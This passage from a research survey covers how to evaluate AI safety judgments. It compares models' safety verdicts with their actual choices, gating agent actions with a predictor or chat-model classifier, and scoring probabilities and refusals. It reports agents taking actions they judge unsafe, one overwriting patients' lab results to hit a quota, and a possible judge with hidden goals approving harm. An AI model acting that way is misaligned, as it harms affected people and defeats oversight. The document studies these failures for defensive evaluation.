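Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, compared verdicts with choices more directly. They wrote 300 pairs of situations in which a model is about to take a particular action, such as sending a file to a recipient. The two situations in a pair differ in a single fact, which makes the action safe in one and unsafe in the other. There are four kinds of fact, with 75 pairs each:

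- **Authorization:** whether a record authorizes the action.
- **Constraint:** whether an explicit rule permits it.
- **Effect:** what the action would do. For example, the file may contain individual medical data or only regional totals.
- **Scope or consent:** whether the agreed purpose or audience covers it.

Six models responded to every situation through three interfaces. In *verdict*, the model acts as an outside reviewer and answers ALLOW or BLOCK. In *admit or stop*, the model acts as the agent and must either issue the exact action or stop. In *free choice*, the agent may also choose a different action.

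Chen and colleagues measure how much the changed fact affects the response, which they call *sensitivity*:

verdict: P(BLOCK | unsafe) − P(BLOCK | safe)
admit or stop, and free choice: P(action | safe) − P(action | unsafe).

Qwen, for example, answered BLOCK in 74.2% of the unsafe cases and 1.0% of the safe ones. Its verdict sensitivity is the difference, 73.2 points. A model that blocks everything or blocks nothing scores zero.

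| Model | Verdict | Admit or stop | Free choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

All six models were less sensitive when they chose an action than when they judged one, but the size of the drop varied widely. GLM answered BLOCK for 59.4% of the unsafe actions but took 98.3% of them when it had a free choice. It ranked third at judging actions and last at choosing them. Someone choosing between GLM and Mistral based on their verdicts would have picked GLM, which was the worse agent.

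The drop also depended on the kind of fact, and models differed even on the same kind. When an explicit rule forbade the action, Mistral's sensitivity fell only from 86.7 to 78.7 points, while DeepSeek's fell from 88.3 to 5.8. Six models and four kinds of fact give 24 results for each interface. Chen and colleagues ranked these results within each interface and compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. The correlation was 0.817 between the verdict and admit-or-stop interfaces, but only 0.470 between the verdict and free-choice interfaces.

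In all 24 results, sensitivity was lower for free choice than for the verdict. Good verdicts were therefore only weak evidence that a model would act well, although poor verdicts suggested that it would act badly.

Some of the drop may come from the prompts. The verdict prompts ask whether the action is unsafe or breaks a constraint. The free-choice prompt tells the model to continue the workflow and never mentions safety, so the model may take an unsafe action without having judged it. Deployed agents often get no reminder about safety either, so the low scores still matter, but they don't show that a model always acts against a judgment it has made.

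### Framing and available actions

"Admit or stop" differs from free choice in both its wording and its options. To separate the effects of wording and options, Chen and colleagues ran a *two-by-two experiment*, testing every combination of two wordings and two sets of options. In the "checkpoint" wording, they told the model that its response was only a decision, that no tool would run and that there would be no further turn. In the "natural" wording, they asked it to continue the work. They tested each wording with just two options (issue the action or stop) and with an open set that included other actions.

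| Model | Checkpoint, two options | Checkpoint, open | Natural, two options | Natural, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 68.3 | 49.2 | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| MiniMax | 48.6 | 40.9 | 32.1 | 40.6 |
| GLM | 36.1 | 25.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| Gemma | 28.1 | 25.0 | 2.2 | 18.0 |
| Mistral | 44.8 | 35.1 | 19.9 | 38.2 |
| DeepSeek | 41.1 | 32.8 | 42.1 | 9.7 |

The effect of the wording is the average difference between checkpoint and natural across the two sets of options. For DeepSeek it is

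½ × [(41.1 − 42.1) + (32.8 − 9.7)] ≈ 11 points.

This average is positive for all six models, from 8.4 points for MiniMax to 29.3 for GLM. A test that looks like a checkpoint therefore tends to make an agent appear more responsive to safety facts than it is in ordinary work. This holds only on average, since the checkpoint wording lowered DeepSeek's sensitivity by a point when there were two options and Mistral's by three when the choice was open. The wording also changed several cues at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered.

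Limiting the choice to two options made some models more sensitive and others less. Averaged over the two wordings, it raised DeepSeek's sensitivity by 20.4 points and Qwen's by 13.1, but lowered Gemma's by 6.3 and Mistral's by 4.3. When the models could choose a different action, they did so in only 111 of 21,600 responses. Even so, having other actions available changed how often they took the proposed one.

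The two effects also depend on each other. Opening the choice lowered DeepSeek's sensitivity by 8.3 points with the checkpoint wording and by 32.4 points with the natural wording. With the natural wording, it raised Mistral's sensitivity by 18.3 points.

### Why no single correction works

Neither subtracting a fixed amount nor multiplying by a fixed fraction accurately converts a verdict score into an action score. Subtracting the average drop for these six models, 35.4 points, would give GLM an action score of 23.4 and Mistral 18.5, but their real scores are 1.7 and 37.7. A fixed fraction fails because GLM's action score is 3% of its verdict score, while Mistral's is 70%.

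Even a more complicated formula would put GLM and Mistral in the wrong order if it turned higher verdict scores into higher action scores, because GLM scores higher than Mistral on verdicts and lower on free choice. An evaluator could work out a separate correction for each model, but only by measuring the model's actions, which would make the correction unnecessary. A predictor on its own takes no actions, so an evaluator couldn't work out a correction for it this way.

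### Longer tasks and stronger models

*SameFact* records only the model's first response, before any tool runs. An agent might later stop or do something worse. Several of the six models are mid-sized (Qwen, Gemma and Mistral have 24 to 27 billion parameters), and none is a leading model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The test items are also imperfect. Two people checked 120 of the pairs, and both passed 105 of them on every criterion.

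Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) tested longer tasks in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, and have since updated their results with models from 2026. Each of their 40 scenarios gives an agent up to 50 steps and a performance target that conflicts with a rule. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. An agent running on MiniMax-M2.7 overwrote the laboratory results of the other 25.

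Across 12 models, the share of runs with a deliberate violation ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. The researchers asked each model to judge its own runs in a separate session, and the models recognized 247 of their 298 bad runs (83%) as unethical. That figure probably overstates how well they judge, because a finished record is easier to assess than a proposed action. It also covers only bad runs, so a model that condemned everything would score 100%. Still, the gap between judging and choosing clearly isn't confined to first actions or mid-sized models.

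Nor is a gap between a model's judgment and its actions inevitable. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested two chat models built from the same base model, one by Meta and one by the research institute Ai2. Meta's model acted against its own judgment under pressure, while Ai2's showed no detectable gap. The difference must therefore come from the later training.

The same study shows that part of a measured gap can come from unequal time to reason. The models reasoned before giving a verdict but had to choose an action immediately, with a single letter. On scenarios selected for how OLMo-3-7B behaved in them, the model took an action it had judged wrong 19% of the time, and still did so 10% of the time after the researchers removed the pressure. Letting the models that showed a gap reason about the stakes before acting brought their choices closer to their verdicts.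 An evaluator should therefore allow as much reasoning before an action as before a verdict.

### The predictor as a gate on actions

A verdict from outside may influence an agent's choice of action more than its own judgment does. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of three open models. Changes that strongly pushed a model's verdict towards BLOCK had at most 4% as much effect on its preferred action as changes of the same size aimed directly at the action. But adding a BLOCK verdict to the prompt strongly shifted the preferred action.

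In the Scientist AI design, a scaffold enforces the verdict instead of relying on the agent to heed it. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a scaffold that receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions. The Predictor assesses each consequential action before it happens, and the scaffold blocks any action above the threshold, as in the upload example. Nobody has yet published a test of this arrangement with a working Scientist AI, so the following points are inferences from the design and from results for chat models.

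Ordinary code applies the rule, so the predictor's verdict determines what the gate blocks, however urgent the customer's complaint is. In this arrangement, testing the predictor's verdicts also tests what the gate will block, provided that the evaluator uses the same threshold and the same kind of statement as the scaffold.

Errors of judgment pass straight through for the same reason. If the predictor gives the data thief's upload a probability of 0.02, the code sends the file. The chance that a harmful action goes ahead is

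P(harmful action runs) = P(something proposes it) × P(the gate misses it | something proposes it).

A benchmark with a fixed list of actions estimates the second factor only for those actions. A blocked agent may try another route, and each attempt is another chance for the gate to make a mistake. If an agent tries ten versions of a harmful action and the gate has an independent 5% chance of missing each, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

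Small risks also add up over a long task. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) tested several gates in a simple simulated world. Even a gate that knew the true risk of each action allowed many deaths when its threshold was 0.1. A very cautious gate rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but achieved little.

A gate can only remove actions, so something else has to propose them. If that is a chat agent, the complete system's usefulness and remaining risk both depend on that agent. If the agent proposes only harmless actions, even a poor gate will let no harmful ones through. A comparison of two gates should therefore use the same agent to propose actions for both.

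### The fair rival

A chat model can also serve as the gate. In Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a classifier reviews each action of the company's coding agent before it runs and blocks risky ones, so the agent has to try a different approach. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a chat model, when Anthropic introduced the feature. Bengio and colleagues say that a full Scientist AI would replace guardrails built on language models.

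The *SameFact* figures suggest how much such a gate could achieve. Suppose that each model's own verdict had decided whether its freely chosen action went ahead. GLM chose 98.3% of the unsafe actions, and its verdicts missed 40.6%. The share that it both chose and missed must be at least 98.3 + 40.6 − 100 = 38.9% and at most 40.6%. The same calculation gives a range for each model:

| Model | Unsafe actions taken without a gate | Unsafe actions taken with its own verdict as the gate | Safe actions its verdict would block |
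|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 58.0% | 0–25.8% | 1.0% |
| MiniMax | 59.6% | 0–27.5% | 2.0% |
| Mistral | 62.3% | 8.4–46.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemma | 74.9% | 18.9–44.0% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek | 89.2% | 35.9–46.7% | 0.4% |
| GLM | 98.3% | 38.9–40.6% | 0.6% |

Chen and colleagues did not run this test, and the calculation allows no second attempt after a block. But for every model, even the worst case is better than acting without a gate, and the verdicts would block very few safe actions.

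Suppose a predictor also missed 40% of the unsafe actions. As a gate on GLM, it would cut the share of unsafe actions that went ahead from 98.3% to about 40%. If the evaluator compared this only with GLM acting alone, the predictor would appear to improve safety by 58 points. But GLM's own verdicts would have done just as well as the gate in the same scaffold, so the improvement would come from having a gate, not from the predictor.

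The evaluator should therefore test the same agent alone, with a chat model as the gate, and with the predictor as the gate. Comparing the two gates shows whether the predictor judges actions better than a chat model does. Testing the agent alone is still necessary because some people run agents without a gate and need to know what adding one would achieve.

If the same chat model proposes actions and judges them at the gate, it may overlook the same danger twice, so the evaluator should also try a different chat model as the judge. LawZero is more concerned that a chat model could have hidden goals and deliberately approve harmful actions. A model that did so only in rare, important cases could still match the predictor's average score.

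## Converting probabilities, replies and refusals into comparable outputs

To compare a predictor with a chat model as gates on the same agent, an evaluator needs their outputs in the same form. For the upload to the data thief, the predictor returns 0.12 and the chat model writes that the upload looks unsafe. The evaluator can turn the chat model's reply into a probability, or the predictor's probability into a verdict or a reply. Each conversion loses something:

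| Conversion | What goes in | What comes out | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | The model's probabilities for "Yes" and "No" as the next word | A probability | Refusals and any other reply |
| Stated probability | A reply such as "about 10%" | A probability | Fine distinctions, because models prefer round numbers |
| Repeated samples | Many replies to the same question | The share that give each answer | Rare answers, and doubt that never changes the answer |
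| Threshold | A probability | A verdict | How close the decision was |
| Ranking | Several candidate replies | One reply | Any answer that is not on the list |
| Grading | A reply in free text | A code or a score | Hedges and reasons |

### Token probabilities of the answer options

An evaluator can ask a chat model whether the upload will expose customers' data and tell it to answer "Yes" or "No". Before the model writes anything, it computes a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator reads the two that matter and divides by their sum:

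P(Yes) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)).

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, do the same with the letters of four-option questions. The method takes little compute because the model processes the question only once. "Yes" is now a claim about the upload, so its probability is better evidence of the model's judgment than the probability of "flat" in a forum post, although it is still the chance that the model would write "Yes" at this point.

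Dividing the probability of "Yes" by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" leaves out everything else the model might have written. Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.03, "No" has 0.01, and openings such as "I" or "Sure" share the other 0.96. The result is 0.75, although the model would begin with "Yes" or "No" only 4% of the time. If most of the other openings lead to a refusal, the evaluator has scored an answer that users would rarely see.

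In tests published in 2024, a model's most probable first token often didn't match its written answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two for six instruction-tuned models. On opinion questions, they disagreed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals caused much, but not all, of the disagreement. The smallest model refused every question about moral scenarios in MMLU, although its token probabilities still favored a letter for each one. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that Gemma-7b scored 30.2% on MMLU by its first token and 50.8% by its written answers.

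Those models are obsolete, and the mismatch never affected every model. One Mistral model in the follow-up scored almost the same by both methods (53.2% and 53.6%) because it usually began with the letter, as instructed. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari et al., 2025) found that token probabilities and generated letters gave equivalent results for open models. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko et al., 2025) found that likelihoods were steadier than generated answers for Llama 3.1 8B, with an average standard deviation of 0.013 against 0.020. An evaluator can check a new model by having it write out answers to some of the items and counting how often they differ from the answers its token probabilities favour. The check should include items that the model is likely to refuse, which are common in safety benchmarks.

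### Probabilities stated in words

Asking the chat model for a percentage takes one reply and works with any model that follows instructions. The result is self-reported confidence, which may not match the model's token probabilities or its behaviour.

Stated percentages are also coarse. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier work by Xiong and colleagues in which most stated confidences fell between 80% and 100% and were multiples of five. Terranova and colleagues saw the same clustering at multiples of five. A company that blocks uploads at a 2% risk of harm would get little use from a model whose nearest estimates are 0% and 5%.

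A hybrid method gives finer numbers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes starting the model's confidence with "0." and reading the probability P(d) of each possible next digit d. The estimate is the average

c = Σ P(d) × (d/10 + 0.05),

where 0.05 moves each digit to the middle of its range. If the model gives probabilities of 0.6 to the digit 0, 0.3 to 1 and 0.1 to 2, then c is 0.10. The evaluator needs access to token probabilities for this, so it doesn't work with every commercial model.

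### The frequency of an answer over repeated samples

The evaluator can also ask the same question many times and count the answers. This needs no special access, but the cost grows with the number of replies. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the standard error of its frequency in n independent samples is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

If the true probability is 0.8, an estimate from 20 sampled replies has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 20) ≈ 0.09, so estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 would both be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.01 would take 1,600 replies per item.

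Small probabilities are a particular problem for a safety gate. If a model labels an upload harmful 2% of the time, there is a 67% chance that none of 20 sampled replies will do so, which makes the estimate zero. If the true rate is 12% and the company blocks uploads with an estimate of at least 10%, there is a 29% chance that the upload will be labeled harmful in at most one of the 20 replies and go through. These errors partly cancel in an average over many items, but the verdict on each upload depends on a single estimate.

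Taking more samples doesn't help estimate a model's confidence if it always gives the same answer. A person who thinks rain is 70% likely, and has to answer yes or no, may sensibly say yes every time. Language models can behave similarly. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) told GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 0.70 and 0.30. This shows that giving the same answer every time need not mean certainty, although the test supplied the probabilities and so didn't directly measure a model's own doubt about a fact.

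### Which models permit each route

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can use stated probabilities, repeated samples and token probabilities. Users of commercial models can generally use the first two, but access to token probabilities has become inconsistent.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, a guide to using Claude through software written for OpenAI's models, lists the settings that request token probabilities as "ignored". Each call made this way returns one reply, so 20 samples take 20 calls. The Chinese version, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, adds that Claude 4.7 and later models reject any *temperature* below 1, but the English version still lists temperatures from 0 to 1 as supported. Temperature controls how random the replies are, so a frequency measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

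For OpenAI's and Google's models, much of the evidence comes from users' posts on the companies' forums. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", but reports still getting some from GPT-5.1. According to *GPT-5.1/5.2*, that worked with reasoning switched off and stopped when the user forced the answer into a fixed data format. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to get the probabilities of up to 20 alternative tokens, but users in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* describe requests to Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro that worked one day and failed the next. An evaluator who builds a benchmark on token probabilities may therefore be unable to repeat it on the next model, or even on the same model later.

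Switching off a model's reasoning to read its token probabilities changes the system under test. Leaving it on makes the probabilities less informative, because a model that has just concluded "this upload is harmful" will almost certainly write "Yes" next, however doubtful the reasoning was. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) reports that raw token probabilities in mathematical answers are often saturated, meaning close to 1. It also reports that combining the probabilities over the whole chain of reasoning separated right answers from wrong ones better.

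### Comparisons of the three routes

Terranova and colleagues tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Their main measure was *calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Confidence taken from token probabilities had the lowest error, followed by the frequency of an answer over ten samples, hedges such as "probably", and stated percentages.

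The order changed for free-text answers, where hedges had a lower calibration error (0.49) than averaged token probabilities (0.54). The researchers averaged the probabilities of the tokens in each answer because there were no options to compare, but this average partly measures how fluent the sentence is. They ran this check only on a few mid-sized models.

The prompt can also change whether stated or token probabilities look better calibrated. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, used answers from five open models to four sets of questions. They kept each answer, its stated probability and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probabilities. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The method with the lower calibration error changed in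 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The effect was mostly smaller when the models chose a letter from a list, so it may also be smaller for yes-or-no safety items.

A threshold chosen with one prompt is unreliable with another. If a company sets a threshold of 0.50 using scores from the prompt in its own software, but an evaluator gets scores by asking the question without that prompt, a filter using that threshold may let through nearly everything even though the model hasn't changed.

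Most of these comparisons measure a model's confidence in its own answer, but in a predictor's benchmark the evaluator supplies the statement. Kim and Kang also tested this case by giving models an answer to rate. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong one, and in 46% of pairs they gave both the same number. The wording of a correct answer made a larger difference. On one question set, models gave the standard form of an answer 0.114 more confidence than an equally correct alternative.

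The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger chat agents may do much better. The result is still a reason to be cautious about asking for a bare percentage. A chat agent that gives poor percentages may be bad at recognizing harm, or it may recognize harm but be bad at putting a number on it. Testing the agent with more than one method of getting its judgments helps to tell these apart. As with prompts, the evaluator should choose the main method using items separate from the test items.

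### Calibration before and after instruction training

Some of the chat agent's difficulty comes from its training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models before and after instruction training. On MMLU, the training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average, but also raised the calibration error of the token probabilities by 13.1 points. Formatting the question as a chat added another 2.7 points to the error.

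The kind of training a model receives affects its calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of one Mistral model. The original and a version trained to imitate example replies were fairly well calibrated, while a version also trained on people's preferences between replies was much worse. Jang and colleagues found a similar pattern in how well models follow a requested distribution. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible, OLMo-2 scored 0.24 before instruction training, then 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44 after each of its three stages.

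Terranova and colleagues found that instruction training improved the probabilities models state, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that it made them worse, raising the average calibration error from 0.39 to 0.61. The results probably differ because the studies asked different questions. Terranova and colleagues measured a model's confidence in the answer it had chosen, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had it rate all four options. Only 25% of those options were correct, so a model that called every option 85% likely would have a calibration error of 0.60.

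Rating every option is closer to what a predictor does, because many of the statements in a benchmark will be false. Instruction-trained models also look worst at this task. An easy part of the remedy is to put the statement in the user's message, because models stated confidences 18 points higher, on average, when the answer appeared as their own earlier reply.

These results suggest adding a base model, which has had no instruction training, to the comparison. If the predictor is better calibrated than every chat agent, LawZero's sorted data and training target may be the reason, but a base model might do equally well because nobody has trained it to please users. If the predictor also beats a base model of similar size and knowledge, the case for LawZero's method is much stronger.

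An evaluator can also *recalibrate* a system's probabilities, which means correcting them based on how accurate they were on separate items. For example, if answers the system gave with 90% confidence were right only 70% of the time, the evaluator can change a stated 90% to 70%. This is legitimate if the company would make the same correction when the system is in use, and if the evaluator offers it to both systems. Kim and Kang found that a correction fitted under one prompt did not carry over to another.

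### From a probability to a verdict or a reply

A threshold is enough to turn the predictor's probability into a verdict. With a threshold of 0.10, probabilities of 0.12 and 0.95 both become "block", so the verdict no longer distinguishes a borderline case from an obvious one.

The predictor writes no text, so producing a reply requires a scaffold that collects candidate replies, turns each into a statement, gets the predictor's probability for each statement, and returns the most probable reply. Among the candidate owners of the receiving address, the auditor had the highest probability, 0.30, so the scaffold would answer "the auditor". The scaffold also needs a rule for whether to add "probably" or give no answer when the highest probability is this low.

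The quality of the reply then depends heavily on where the candidates came from:

P(correct reply) = P(the list contains one) × P(the predictor ranks it first | the list contains one).

Suppose the predictor picks the correct candidate 80% of the time when the source supplies one. The system scores 72% with a source that supplies a correct candidate for 90% of questions, and 48% with a source that does so for 60%. The 24-point difference comes entirely from the source. To measure what the predictor adds, the evaluator should have a chat model choose from the same candidates, and should also record how often the source's own first suggestion was correct.

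A scaffold that always returns the most probable candidate will also tend to give vague or trivial replies. For example, "the address belongs to a company" is always at least as probable as "the address belongs to the company's auditor", because the second statement implies the first. To avoid this, the designer can restrict the candidates to equally specific answers, or ask the predictor a second question, such as whether the reply would settle the customer's complaint. Both methods make the result depend partly on the designer's judgment.

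The evaluator shouldn't assume that choosing from a list and judging statements one by one are the same task for a chat agent either. *MORABLES* contains 709 fables, each with five possible morals. Marcuzzo and colleagues first had models choose the right moral, then asked them to judge whether each moral, shown separately, was true or false. Even the best models contradicted their own choices in roughly 20% of cases.

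### From free text to a grade

When a chat agent replies freely, somebody has to decide what the reply means. Wang, Ma and colleagues labelled 2,070 replies to opinion questions by hand and measured how often automatic methods agreed with the human labels:

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Matching set phrases | 55% |
| Mistral-7B, no examples | 35% |
| Mistral-7B, four examples | 72% |
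| Mistral-7B, trained on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

Without examples, a current model would probably do far better than a small one from 2024. The gain from only 80 labelled replies still matters, because a person can label that many in an afternoon. Phrase matching can misread refusals, as the keyword program did in Gringras's study.

High overall agreement can hide failures on the replies that matter most. In the follow-up by Wang, Hu and colleagues, one small classifier agreed with people on 91.6% of Gemma's replies but had an *F1 score* of only 0.38. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a gap that large suggests the classifier was failing on the rarer categories. In a safety benchmark, these may well include refusals, so the evaluator should report agreement separately for each category.

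Grading errors also affect only the chat agent's score. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of the items and a model judge misgrades 5% of its replies, correct and incorrect alike. The measured score is

0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.86,

so the chat agent loses four points to the judge.

Hedges are hard to convert into numbers because readers understand them differently. Terranova and colleagues asked people for lower and upper bounds on how confident an AI model seemed in answers with various hedges. For the English answers, the bounds averaged 0.39 and 0.61. Japanese speakers gave lower values to highly confident phrases than speakers of the other languages did. An automatic method that looked up the most similar labelled phrases missed people's average by 0.075, and a fine-tuned Llama model missed by 0.183. If the chat agent writes that an upload "may well be harmful", the evaluator should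 convert the phrase into a range and check whether the verdict is the same at both ends.

Refusals need their own code. Wang, Hu and colleagues used separate codes for a refusal, "I do not know" and a claim that none of the options was correct. Converting all three to a probability of 0.5 would record a forecast that the system never made. A value of 0.5 would block the upload at a threshold of 0.10 and allow it at 0.60.

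The code for "I do not know" records uncertainty, which the predictor expresses through its probability. The code for a refusal is closer to the guardrail's "noprediction", which can hide a probability close to 0 or 1. Treating "noprediction" as a sign of doubt would misrepresent the system in cases where its answer may be most accurate.

When an evaluator samples a system's replies repeatedly, they have to decide whether to include refusals in the total. Suppose that of 20 replies about the upload, 8 say "unsafe", 2 say "safe" and 10 are refusals. The frequency of "unsafe" is 0.40 among all replies and 0.80 among those that answered. A company that blocks at 0.50 would send the file under the first calculation and stop it under the second, so the evaluator should publish all three counts.

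## Scoring probabilities, decisions and abstentions

An evaluator comparing a predictor that gives probabilities with a chat agent that gives verdicts needs comparable scores for the two. A verdict can be marked right or wrong against an answer key, but a probability of 0.12 on a single item cannot. Weather forecasters and doctors have faced the same problem, and their methods can be used for safety benchmarks with few changes.

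### Rules that reward accurate probabilities

A *scoring rule* turns a stated probability and the actual outcome into a number of points. The simplest rule awards the probability that the system gave to what really happened. A system that says 0.8 then gets 0.8 points if the statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide from a website that runs forecasting contests, uses a fair die to explain what is wrong with this. The chance of a six is about 17%, but a forecaster can expect more points for stating 5%. These are the average scores over many rolls, with two better rules for comparison:

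| Stated chance of a six | Simple rule (higher is better) | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.1525 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 | 0.1389 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 | 0.1567 |

The simple rule gives its best score to the wrong probability, a fault that *proper* scoring rules avoid. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they actually hold, and as strictly proper if no other forecast does as well.

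The **Brier score** is the average squared distance between the probabilities and the outcomes. For n statements, with pᵢ for the stated probability and yᵢ equal to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false,

Brier = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 1. To see that the rule is proper, suppose that a system's real probability for a statement is q and it states p. Its expected score is

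q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The system can't change q(1 − q), the uncertainty in the question itself. It can only reduce (p − q)², which is smallest when the system states p = q.

The **logarithmic score** is ln(p), where p is the probability the system assigned to the outcome that occurred. A perfect score is 0, and there is no lower limit. The rule is also strictly proper.

Whether a scoring rule is proper matters even when a system isn't trying to get a high score. Under the simple rule, an evaluator would rank a system that exaggerates above one that reports the same judgments accurately.

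The two proper scoring rules, Brier and logarithmic, differ most on rare events, which are often the important ones in safety. Suppose the real risk of an upload is 1% and the predicted risk is 0.1%, a tenfold underestimate. The expected Brier score worsens by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. If the real risk is 50% and the predicted risk is 59%, it worsens by 0.0081, which is 100 times as much. The expected logarithmic score worsens by about 0.014 in the first case and 0.016 in the second, so it penalizes the two mistakes almost equally. An evaluator who cares about rare disasters should therefore report the logarithmic score as well as the Brier score.

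A weakness of the logarithmic score is that a few extreme errors can dominate the average. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% improves their score by 0.009 if right and worsens it by 2.3 if wrong.

### What happens when a verdict enters as a probability

*Example.* An evaluator has five statements, of which four are true. The predictor gives each of them 0.8. The chat agent may answer only "true" or "false", and answers "true" every time. If a probability above 0.5 counts as "true", both systems are right 80% of the time. The evaluator then enters the agent's "true" as a probability of 1 and calculates the Brier scores:

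predictor: (4 × 0.2² + 1 × 0.8²) / 5 = 0.16
chat agent: (4 × 0² + 1 × 1²) / 5 = 0.20.

The predictor has the better score, but neither system's output indicated which statement was false. The agent may also have had 80% confidence each time, but the evaluator didn't allow it to express doubt.

The logarithmic score makes the gap much wider. The predictor's average is −0.50, while the agent's is minus infinity, because it gave a probability of zero to something that happened. Metaculus avoids infinite scores by limiting probabilities to between 0.1% and 99.9%. With such limits, the agent's score depends mainly on which limits the evaluator chooses. It would be −1.38 with Metaculus's limits and −0.93 with limits of 1% and 99%.

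The best remedy is to let the chat agent give a probability by one of the methods in the previous section. If only verdicts are available, the evaluator can replace each one with its hit rate. For example, if the agent's "true" is correct 80% of the time on a separate set of items, the evaluator enters 0.8 instead of 1, and both systems then score 0.16. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) describes this option for medical tests that return only "positive" or "negative".

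The correction can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 10 of 100 proposed actions are harmful, and a useless predictor gives every action a probability of 0.10. Its Brier score is

0.10 × 0.90² + 0.90 × 0.10² = 0.09.

Suppose 10 of 100 actions are harmful, and a chat agent blocks 8 of them along with 9 harmless ones. If its verdicts are entered as probabilities of 0 and 1, its Brier score equals its error rate, 0.11. A predictor that gives every action a 10% chance of being harmful gets a better (lower) score of 0.09, even though it can't tell any two actions apart and the agent catches most of the harm. If each verdict is replaced with the share of actions given that verdict that were harmful (8 of the 17 blocked and 2 of the 83 allowed), the agent's score improves to about 0.06, which is better than the predictor's.

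The Brier score isn't a good guide to decisions, even when each test result is converted to a probability using its hit rate, the share of patients with that result who have the disease. Assel and colleagues imagine a disease that 20% of patients have, and that is fatal if missed but easy to cure if caught. One test catches 95% of cases but gives false alarms to 50% of healthy patients. Another catches only 50% of cases but gives false alarms to only 5% of healthy patients. Doctors would want the first test, but the second gets the better (lower) Brier score, both with hit rates (0.117 against 0.139) and with results scored as 1 or 0 (0.14 against 0.41). This happens because the score counts a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad, and most patients are healthy, so the first test's extra false alarms outweigh the extra cases it catches.

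The same paper compares the sensitive test with a statistical model that badly underestimates risk: it estimates about 3% for a patient whose real risk is 20%. When hit rates aren't used, the model's Brier score of 0.176 is much better than the test's 0.41, although the test would save more lives. Assel and colleagues looked for situations where they expected the Brier score to fail, so their examples don't show how often it does. But a safety gate resembles their examples, since harmful actions are usually rare and missing one may do far more harm than a delay.

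### One point against a curve

The evaluator can instead plot each system's mistakes without combining them. The vertical axis shows the share of harmful actions that the system blocks, and the horizontal axis shows the share of harmless actions that it blocks. A perfect gate would be in the top left corner.

The chat agent in the example blocks 80% of the harmful actions and 10% of the harmless ones, which makes one point. The predictor's position depends on the threshold. A high threshold blocks little of either kind, and lowering it blocks more of both. Trying every threshold therefore produces a curve, known as an *ROC curve*, from the bottom left corner to the top right. These are three points on it, with invented figures:

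| System | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor, threshold 0.5 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 2 of 90 (2%) |
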